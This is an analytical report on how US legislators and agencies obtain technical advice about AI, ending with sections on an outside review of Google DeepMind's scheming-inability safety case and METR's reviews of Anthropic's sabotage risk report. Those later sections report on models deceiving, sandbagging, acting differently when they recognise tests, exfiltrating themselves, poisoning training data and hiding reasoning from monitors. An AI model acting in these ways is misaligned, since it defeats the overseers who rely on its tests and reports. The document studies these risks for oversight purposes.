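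In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You assembled records of 755,540 witnesses who appeared before congressional committees between 1960 and 2018. About 17 per cent came from companies, farm groups and trade associations, 8 per cent from universities and think tanks, and 25 per cent from the federal government. At the AI hearings, by contrast, at least 11 of the 21 witnesses represented companies or trade associations, if the news organisations count as businesses, seven came from universities or think tanks, and none was a federal official.

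Business was therefore heavily over-represented, but so were researchers. People whose job was to understand AI on the government's behalf were missing. Ban and colleagues found that federal officials and researchers gave the most analytical testimony, measured by the share of words associated with testable statements about policy. The differences were small, with an official using about 32 more of these words than an ordinary citizen in testimony of some 1,900 words. The measure also doesn't show whether a statement is true, and an engineer may speak very analytically about a product his company wants to sell.

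According to Ban and colleagues, committees also invite more officials, researchers and companies when they are exploring a subject, and more unions, trade associations and membership groups when they are considering a particular bill. The chair has the final say on witnesses, although the minority party can call some of its own. Six hearings by one subcommittee are a small sample, and federal officials may have advised the senators outside those hearings.

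### What commenters sent to the agencies

When a US agency is planning a rule or wants information, it publishes a notice and collects the replies in a public file called a docket. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 dockets about AI from ten agencies, choosing only dockets that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. The study kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments it obtained, excluding near-identical letters from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

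The researchers used an AI model to extract every source cited in the comments and checked its accuracy against documents they had marked up by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare commenters at equal length. The table gives that model's estimates for a comment of typical length.

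| Commenter | Sources cited | Research articles cited, relative to a business |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| University | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and most of those were websites. Their trade associations cited about as little research, but more than three times as many legal sources and over twice as many government documents. Tran and colleagues suspect a division of labour, in which companies write from their own experience and their associations argue in the legal terms that agencies use.

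These figures show that AI companies' public comments contain less technical evidence than other people's. If the companies were swamping agencies with technical material through comments, theirs should contain more. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to the kind of information capture Wagner theorized.

The study is not well designed to detect whether officials receive too much material, however. It compares comments of equal length, which removes the differences in length that were a large part of Wagner's concern. The researchers also left out extra attachments, which were mostly duplicates or supporting material such as research papers and news articles, because they wanted to study what commenters cited directly, but officials have to deal with the attachments too. Businesses sent 709 of the 2,664 remaining comments, more than any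 other type of commenter.

Counting citations also misses facts that only a developer knows. Suppose a company tells an agency, without citing anything, that its model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests in internal tests, while a university sends a comment of the same length with ten references. By this measure the university has supplied more evidence, and an official can look all of it up. The company's claim may matter more to the decision, but the official cannot check it. If the company does publish a technical report on its tests, the study may well count the report as a website, a category that also covers blog posts and news. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the cited websites contain.

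More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once. Companies did not stand out, which surprised the researchers because an earlier study of public health consultations had found that industry relied on its own evidence more than others did. Just 38 organisations (13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. A regulator worried about one-sided evidence would do better to watch for these organisations than to suspect a whole sector.

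Among research articles alone, universities cited their own work most, in 40 per cent of cases compared with 16 per cent for businesses. These figures contradict the paper's discussion section, which describes businesses as the group that most often cites its own research. Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 64 per cent of the research that businesses cited from their own staff, compared with 39 per cent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues offer it as a lead for further work.

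Preprints made up 42 per cent of the research that commenters cited, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later passed peer review. AI research moves so fast that an agency that ignored preprints would be working from old results, but an agency that used them would need staff who could judge work that had not yet been peer reviewed.

Tran and colleagues also borrow the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow a policymaker's choices, and "honest brokers", who use it to widen them. They describe businesses as advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, because the civil society groups cited a broad mixture of sources. That inference is too strong, because a campaign group can cite statutes, scientific papers and news stories that all support the one policy it wants,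 and the researchers concede that their data do not record which options a comment favours.

The researchers could not measure whether any of this evidence changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not produced one. The earlier research they review, on other subjects, is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 rules and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Companies can also lobby officials, which leaves no comment in a docket to count.

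### The office Congress used to have

For more than two decades Congress employed its own staff to assess competing technical claims. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes this history. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often relied for expert advice on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. He meant government scientists, but his objection applies equally to a company's engineers.

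Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set its policies and appointed its director. The board or the chair of any committee could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board, but other members of Congress could not request one. The office could require federal agencies to give it information, and the board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. Congress limited the staff to 143 from the mid-1980s. The law did not allow the office to run laboratories, so the staff assembled and weighed other people's findings with help from contractors and advisory panels. They set out the options and their likely effects without recommending one.

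The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, which argues for reviving the office, describes how this worked in a dispute over explosives. In 1980 Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add chemical markers to explosives so that police could trace a bomb from its debris. The manufacturers said the markers would be costly and ineffective. Police forces, airport safety officials and weapons engineers also sent in information, some of it contradictory. The OTA concluded that the markers could help investigators, but raised concerns about their safety and the cost of a tracing system. Congress decided against the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, but it had not had to rely on their account of the technical problems.

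Three years later the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to investigate leaks. The OTA reported that the machines could detect stress but could not reliably tell whether lying had caused it, and Congress suspended the plan while it considered the evidence. In both disputes, supporters or opponents of a technology had made a claim about what it could do, and someone without a stake in the answer examined the claim before Congress voted.

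In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half of those who replied called the Office of Technology Assessment very useful and none called it not useful, according to The New Republic. Three years later, the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute and the left-leaning Brookings Institution concluded that members of both parties considered it highly credible. The Congressional Research Service's history also records criticism. Senator Jim Sasser told the office in 1979 that his colleagues accused it of producing mediocre studies that gathered dust in a warehouse. Some reports took 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said that the office's reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision.

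The most damaging criticism was that the office leaned towards the Democrats, who had controlled the House throughout the office's existence. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield against ballistic missiles. Experts from the missile programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the accuracy of the OTA's study. The director asked three analysts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. The same Heritage paper praised the office's quality control. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, said the OTA could see that the technology would not work as claimed and had said so. The office's board had equal numbers from each party, but this did not protect it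 from this kind of dispute.

### Why it closed and what replaced it

Republicans won the House in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government, beginning with Congress itself. Ron Packard, who led the subcommittee responsible for the budget of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), argued that the office duplicated work other agencies could do, though he praised its "good, solid professionals". Congress rejected a proposal to move a smaller version of the office into the Congressional Research Service. In 1995 Congress withdrew the OTA's funding, which had been $21.3 million in its last full year. It did not repeal the 1972 law that established the office, so the OTA still legally exists.

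Ban and colleagues compared two House committees that had requested 55 OTA reports between 1990 and 1995, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, with committees that had rarely used the OTA. After it closed, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks at the two committees fell by at least 24 per cent relative to the others. They argue that a committee needs people who know the field to find a good scientific witness and prepare for the hearing. The evidence is limited because it comes from only two committees, and Congress was also cutting committee staff at the time. If the explanation is right, a legislature that loses its own experts does not make up for the loss with outside ones.

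Congress later turned to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. The GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002 and had completed only 16 by April 2020. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 publications, though these included background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. In January 2019 the GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team, which it planned to expand from 49 people to as many as 140 (GAO, 2019).

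The National Academy of Public Administration reviewed these arrangements for Congress the same year. It recommended strengthening the existing agencies and creating a new science adviser for Congress (Thomas, 2019, *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*). Its panel did not consider reviving the OTA. One member, Michael McCord, explained that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to bring the office back, which made him doubt that support for a revived office would last. By 2024 Congress had given the existing agencies more money but had not created the adviser's office, according to testimony by Takano (2024), a Democratic congressman from California who has led the campaign to revive the OTA.

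Opinions differ on whether the GAO's assessments are as good as the OTA's were, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What to Expect from GAO's New Science and Tech Team* noted criticism of the GAO's methods, but also that the agency had more support among Republicans. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, an article by the advocacy group Center for Study of Responsive Law, describes a proposed cut that put an estimated 2,200 GAO jobs at risk and says agency officials were particularly worried about technology assessment.

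### Advice from the companies

In a 2023 letter, Rep. Mark Takano and his allies argued that members' lack of technical expertise makes it easy for companies to act as Congress's advisers (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2023). The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) similarly argues that Congress should not have to depend on a salesman's summary.

AI companies disagree with one another. The New Republic reports that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements with industry-led standards, Anthropic wants independent evaluators inside companies and slower development, and Nvidia sees no need to slow down. These disagreements help Congress somewhat, as opposing lawyers help a judge. But all three companies make money from AI, and none has much to gain by pointing out a weakness that its own products share, so a member of Congress who listens to all of them may still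 learn very little about what they would all prefer to leave out.

### The bill to revive the office

On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, with three other Democrats, including Don Beyer, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. The bill would amend the 1972 law and rename the old office the Congressional Office of Technology. The sponsors want a source of advice that belongs to Congress, according to *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), published by Beyer's office.

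MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes several provisions that respond to old complaints. Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to reply within 14 days. The board would still approve full assessments, but it would have to balance requests from the two parties as far as practicable. Every year the office would report how many requests it received and completed for each party, and the board would publish the figures. The office would coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication.

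Fourteen days is enough to explain a technical term, identify a gap in a draft bill or suggest questions for a hearing, but not to check a developer's safety claims. The full assessments might do more, but the old office mostly weighed existing evidence, and the companies hold much of the evidence on AI. The 1972 law lets the board subpoena documents, but the parties are evenly represented, so a majority of the full board would need at least one vote from each party.

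The bill would also let the office appoint scientists and engineers from universities, industry and research institutes for up to a year, which would quickly bring in people who understand AI. But an engineer on leave from an AI company might know exactly which test result to ask for, and also know that she would be back on the company's payroll within months. The bill calls for measures to prevent or reduce such conflicts of interest. A firm rule that nobody may work on a question affecting their employer would deal with the most obvious conflicts, but it would also keep the engineer away from the subjects she knows best.

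The GAO now has its own science team, so opponents of reviving the OTA can still argue, as Packard did, that Congress would be paying twice for the same work. Supporters reply that other bodies do a different job. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in 2006 that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, usually tell Congress what to do. Members often want to see the options and decide for themselves. Peha's point is about the National Academies, so it does not settle whether the GAO's team could do what the OTA did.

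Another objection is that such advice cannot really be neutral. Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center, a think tank, that the OTA helped to give a misleading impression of objectivity, because analysts make value judgements when they decide what to study and which effects to count. On AI, an office that began with job losses would give Congress a different picture from one that began with the loss of human control. Letting both parties propose subjects and publishing the count makes those choices visible but does not remove them.

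Congress may also lack the staff to read the evidence it already receives. The National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015. A new office would help committees that have staff to act on its answers, and the academy also wanted Congress to rebuild committee staffing.

Money is the most immediate obstacle to reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* notes that the bill specifies no funding and that the most recent request was for $6 million. The House approved that amount in 2019, but the final budget left it out. Adjusted for inflation, it was less than a fifth of the OTA's last full budget.

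Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and this one arrived with about two months left in the session. If it lapses, its sponsors can reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders are already arguing about a different proposal, a special committee on AI, which some incoming committee leaders oppose because they want to protect their own jurisdictions.

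## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

AI companies publish some of their safety arguments, which anyone can check without a hearing or subpoena. In May 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case arguing that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In April 2026, Stephen Barrett and colleagues published an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They worked almost entirely from public documents and concluded that DeepMind had not justified its claim as strongly as it had stated it.

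### How DeepMind argued

DeepMind used what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, which they had already sketched for an AI model. A developer who can show that a model could not cause serious harm does not have to show that it has good goals, which is much harder. DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if its goals differed from those its developers wanted.

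According to DeepMind, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth to do severe harm. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. Stealth is the ability to get around the people and systems that oversee it. DeepMind thought basic situational awareness would be enough, but that the model's stealth would have to match that of the most skilled humans. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need that level of skill to succeed.

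DeepMind then gave Gemini five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of the awareness tests, in which the task requires more text than a setting lets the model produce at a time. The model succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes the setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally failed the awareness tests and, by DeepMind's account, did worse than people at stealth. DeepMind concluded that the model lacked at least one of the two abilities.

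Severe harm supposedly requires both stealth and awareness, so DeepMind's conclusion holds if the model lacks either one. A reader who is 80 per cent confident that it lacks stealth, and equally confident that it lacks awareness, can be 96 per cent confident in the conclusion if the two judgements could go wrong only for unrelated reasons, because the chance that both are wrong is then 4 per cent. But if a single cause could spoil both sets of tests, her confidence might be little more than 80 per cent. Sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose, is such a cause. DeepMind listed it as a limitation of both sets of tests but, according to the reviewers, gave no reason to rule it out.

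### A notation for finding doubts

The review team had six members, who each spent about a day a week on the work for three months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified what it meant by its headline claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but it had little other contact with the reviewers.

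The reviewers checked DeepMind's diagram of its argument against the rules of a notation called claims-argument-evidence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines the notation's parts. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "The train is safe", and may depend on smaller claims. Evidence is a test result or other item that establishes a relevant fact. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence or smaller claims to the larger claim, and a side claim explains why the rule applies.

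In the hospital shuttle example, the firm didn't write down the side claim that the measured stopping distance includes all the distance the shuttle travels after its sensors detect the person. If it had, the hospital manager could at least have asked about that claim.

Assurance 2.0 adds rules for testing such a structure. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the review, devised it with John Rushby. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), requires evidence that helps distinguish a claim from its alternatives, and a systematic search for doubts, which they call defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A trial in which the shuttle hit the dummy would rebut the firm's claim. Doubt about whether the braking tests included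 the software's delay would undercut the claim until somebody measured the delay.

It is hard to say how much the method contributed, because no second team worked without it for comparison. The reviewers credit it with revealing important concerns. But before the structured analysis, each member read DeepMind's paper alone and listed doubts, and the combined lists already contained many of the points the team later developed. Members with more experience of AI and safety work found more, although everyone had studied the method the week before.

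### The comparison with employees

In the argument about stealth, for example, DeepMind's comparison with human employees depends on three premises, and the reviewers found objections to all three.

| Premise | What DeepMind offered | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm | A short paragraph on past experience | People have caused severe harm under ordinary oversight |
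| Companies will oversee AI at least as closely as employees | An assumption | Companies may economise on oversight, or receive more AI-written code than people can review |
| AI resembles an employee in the ways that matter to an overseer | An assumption | AI works faster, has more opportunities and may outdo people at coding |

DeepMind itself had raised the objections in the last two rows. In its diagram, it labelled the support for the premise about ordinary oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper and considered the comparison an intuitive analogy.

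*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved objection, or "defeater", leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim above it. If ordinary oversight might not stop people, DeepMind has not shown that a model needs the stealth of the most skilled humans. It therefore has not shown that severe harm takes both abilities at the levels it named, so the headline claim is also unsupported, even if every test result is correct.

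DeepMind raised objections to its own safety case but expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind accepted the remaining risks. It had not estimated them or explained why they were acceptable.

DeepMind's claim could still be true, and the company could try to support it by setting a lower threshold for dangerous skill. If a moderately skilled saboteur could get past ordinary oversight, DeepMind would have to show that Gemini was less skilled than that. Some of its tests might support this, since the later Gemini 3 Pro solved only one of four stealth challenges. But its test of whether a model could steer people's decisions would not support it, because current models did so undetected in 35 to 56 per cent of cases, according to the reviewers.

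The reviewers also objected to the idea that a model needs both abilities to do harm. A model with little situational awareness might do harm if its users supplied the information it lacked, and a model with little stealth might do harm if the people around it approved of what it was doing. They therefore recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacked both abilities, not just one.

### What the claim covered

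DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm. In another 2025 paper, its researchers had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that until society agreed on a threshold, DeepMind had to state what scale of harm its safety case covered. They defined severe harm as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands, a definition they took from a New York law and British security guidance.

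The headline claim was also broader than the argument supporting it. The claim in the diagram covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, but DeepMind's text was about harm through scheming. DeepMind called the models "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract but said in the diagram that they "could not" do harm.

DeepMind wrote that its safety case applied to "internal deployment". The reviewers could not tell whether this meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and a large cloud computing business. The scope affects how much damage a failure could do, and therefore how strong the evidence should be. DeepMind also had not described which teams would use the model, for what tasks, or who would oversee them.

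The reviewers drew up their own model of the deployed system to work out what the safety case was about. They listed eleven components, including the model's memory, its tools, the monitoring software and the people who approve its work, and argued that DeepMind had tested only the language model at the centre. This somewhat overstates the gap, because in many of the tests Gemini acted as an agent on a Linux computer and could edit files. But the tests mostly covered single sessions, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up over weeks using stored notes.

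DeepMind's safety case lacked much of the supporting material that engineers in other industries would expect. DeepMind had described three threats, sabotage of code, of research and of decisions, which the reviewers thought a useful start. But it had not published a list of hazards with their causes and severity, a target for acceptable risk, or an estimate of the remaining risk. Boeing gave the wrong hazard rating to an unintended activation of its flight software, but investigators could find that rating and dispute it. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case had to produce a rating themselves. They judged that the possible harm was severe, exposure could be wide and control was uncertain, which in aviation or car-making would call for the most demanding evidence.

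Whether that standard was fair depends on how DeepMind used the paper. The reviewers could not tell whether it had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was exploratory research, and they acknowledged judging it by the standard for a deployment decision. DeepMind had cited the paper in the document it published with the model. But in the September 2025 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy for managing severe risks, DeepMind described its thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and illustrative and attached no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

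DeepMind's next major release gives some support to that choice. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind responded in November 2025 that severe real-world harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. By then the company was using the inability argument to answer a specific finding about a product it was releasing, though it still called this part of its risk assessment exploratory.

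### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

The reviewers challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm by looking for cases in which they had. In two such cases, nobody at the company was hiding anything. On 1 August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The firm lost more than $460 million. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide.

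Knight Capital is the weaker counter-example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm and its oversight was poor. The US market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not adequately reviewed its controls. Investment Executive reports that the firm failed to act on automated email alerts before the market opened. DeepMind could reply that it meant oversight by a competent company, but it had not described its own oversight, so readers cannot tell whether Google's is better than Knight's was.

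The CrowdStrike outage meets the threshold. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The article they cite is more tentative. According to its headline, the outage could cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion, but even half of that would exceed $1 billion. So the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm is false if taken literally.

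DeepMind presumably meant the narrower claim that people who set out to cause severe harm would not get away with it. An accident does not directly refute this. But the outage shows that one approved change can cause enormous damage before anyone reacts, so catching the culprit a day later would not have helped. And if reviewers can pass a harmful change made by mistake, they might also pass one made on purpose, even by someone with no exceptional skill at concealment.

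A defender of DeepMind could answer that accidents like this are rare among the huge number of changes software companies make. Causing one deliberately would require knowing which change would do it and when. That takes knowledge of the surroundings, which is close to what DeepMind means by situational awareness. The outage therefore weakens the claim that a model needs top human-level stealth more than the claim that it needs situational awareness.

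The reviewers also mention in passing the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorised positions that cost the bank billions of euros in 2008. This is a closer test because he was deliberately evading the bank's controls. The example would count against DeepMind if he was less skilled than the best human deceivers, but neither side can settle whether he was, because DeepMind had not defined "top human-level stealth".

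### How much the tests show

DeepMind claimed that severe harm requires basic situational awareness, and labelled its support for this claim "expert consensus". The reviewers traced that support to two sources. Both explain why awareness would help a model deceive its developers, but neither shows what minimum level is necessary. One also discusses misaligned behaviour that requires no awareness.

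The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven for awareness, because nine followed the same pattern as the one about text length, in which the model must realise that it has to edit a settings file. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it.

Two members of the team then weighed the results with confirmation theory, which compares how likely evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. In a hypothetical example, a model without situational awareness fails a set of tests 95 per cent of the time. A model with awareness fails 60 per cent of the time, because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly. Failure is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the model lacks awareness. A reader who was 50 per cent confident that the model lacked awareness should become about 61 per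 cent confident after seeing it fail. If a model with awareness would fail only 10 per cent of the time, her confidence should rise to about 90 per cent.

The reviewers did not publish numbers like these, because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they rated the evidence using five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. For both stealth and awareness, they found moderate confirmation that Gemini did badly at the abilities DeepMind had measured, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. DeepMind's evidence was therefore weakest in linking the test results to real deployment. The two members valued the exercise for making them look at the evidence from different angles, but said its outputs were not directly useful. They recommend it to other reviewers only if they have time.

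Any safety case built on testing alone faces a more basic objection. The reviewers write that in industries where a failure could cause severe harm, developers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. To be 95 per cent confident of that from tests, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure. DeepMind reported results from 50 attempts for Gemini 3 Pro. If a model fails a task in all 50 attempts, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below about 6 per cent.

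No AI company could meet the one-in-a-billion standard by running more tests. Engineers in other fields supplement tests with other evidence, such as design analysis, operating experience and checks on how the company works. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to do the same, including by showing how it controls changes to its models and who can stop a release. They acknowledged that the shortcomings reflect the current state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

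### What public documents could not show

The reviewers saw only public documents. They could establish that DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis, its oversight arrangements or any estimate of the remaining risk, but not whether these existed. At the Mackenzie Valley inquiry, Berger dealt with this problem by ordering the companies to list every relevant study they held, but DeepMind's reviewers had no such power.

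The reviewers spent part of their three months building substitutes for the missing documents. They write that closer contact with Google DeepMind would have let them reject the safety case early, ask for what was missing and then continue. Reviewers with confidential access, such as those the research organisation METR sent to Anthropic, can make such requests.

Reviews that rely on a company's publications also come late. This one came out eleven months after DeepMind's paper, though DeepMind had expected its conclusions to hold only for immediate successors within four months. By then, Gemini 3 Pro was already in use. The company also decides when to publish. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments over its delayed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

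Still, anyone could criticise the published paper without DeepMind's permission, and the company had no control over the result. The reviewers gave DeepMind considerable credit for making this possible. They called its tests thoughtful, commended it for releasing them openly, and found the paper unusually explicit about its reasoning and some of its own weak points. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' disclosures, also notes the detail and the open tests, but adds that DeepMind tested what its models could do and not what they tended to do. The reviewers worried that harsh criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases.

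### What the reviewers recommend

Most of the reviewers' advice to developers is based on what they could not find in the safety case. They say a developer should state which decision a safety case supports, describe the system and where it will run, supply the hazard analysis, name the weakest parts of the argument and explain what would make it invalid. If a developer has to keep something confidential, it should disclose that the material exists, explain its role in the argument and let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions. Where possible, reviewers should be able to run tests themselves and read logs of what the model did.

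Reviewers should try to show that the system is unsafe, as this team did. They should also analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that they do not adopt its assumptions. Members of a review team should work alone before comparing notes.

The reviewers' recommendation that the company be the author of a safety case, instead of named employees, is more debatable. They make it partly because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism. The company also takes responsibility for releasing the model. But Haddon-Cave named individuals after the Nimrod disaster because organisations had let responsibility disappear among them. A company could sign the safety case and still name the person who approved it.

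### DeepMind's later documents

The published review does not include any comments DeepMind made on the draft. DeepMind revised its safety policy in April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, so the timing is too close to tell whether the reviewers influenced it. In the new version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), internal deployment means release to Google employees, so the term covers the whole company. DeepMind applies extra checks to high-risk internal uses, such as building security systems or automating AI research. It also set a formal threshold for stealth and situational awareness, and promised to periodically assess the remaining risk once a model reaches it.

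The new framework still does not define severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the new threshold notably vague and says it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model had reached it. DeepMind requires a safety case only at its higher thresholds, and treats a model below every threshold as an acceptable risk. That judgment rests mostly on the claim that the model lacks dangerous abilities, and DeepMind does not have to set out a full argument for that claim.

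That claim will be harder to make as models improve. The reviewers point out that developers want their models to understand their surroundings and plan well because those abilities make the models useful, but the same abilities would undermine the safety case. Models have also become better at recognising tests. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and typically acted more safely when they recognised that they were being tested.

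The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's safety report on this newer model is 217 pages long, that the model is much more aware of being tested, and that Google could no longer rule out various risk thresholds. Barrett's team needed about four months of one person's full-time work for one round of review on a much smaller argument.

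## METR's reviews of Anthropic, from reading reports to working inside

Barrett's team could judge Google DeepMind only by what the company had published, but METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has had access to confidential material when reviewing the risk assessments of another AI company, Anthropic. METR began in August 2025 by reading a draft report. By October 2026, six of its staff were working inside Anthropic with much the same access as employees.

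METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The companies do give it free access to their models.

### What Anthropic claimed

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, partly as practice for reports its safety policy might later require. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. They used "sabotage" to mean actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They left out harm people might do with a model's help, such as making biological weapons.

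The report covers nine ways this could happen. A model might, for example, do safety research badly on purpose, plant hidden weaknesses in code, poison the training data for later Anthropic models, copy itself out of the company's computers, or distort decisions in a government that uses it. For each, Anthropic listed the obstacles and estimated how much protection they gave.

Anthropic also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. The first two claims are inability arguments like DeepMind's, but the third is not.

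### The first review

A small METR team started work on 20 August 2025. Anthropic gave it the unredacted draft, a critique by an internal team that tests the company's safety arguments, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that METR could get as much out of the model as Anthropic's own staff could.

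METR also wanted to check the answers, so it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

One item on the checklist concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Staff and monitoring software read this text for signs of trouble. If training punishes a model for writing that it could cheat on a task, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

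METR did not accuse Anthropic of hiding anything. The furnace seller in the economists' model knows what is on his certificate, but an AI company may not know all the relevant facts about its own training until someone makes it check. Readers of the public report could not have caught the mistake because it first appeared in a private answer to METR's question.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It mainly objected that Opus 4 might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without reasoning about them in writing, and that the tests would not show this. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised the tests as tests. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, a difficulty that depends heavily on the company's precautions. METR did not consider these objections enough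 to change the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 lacked the ability to do much damage.

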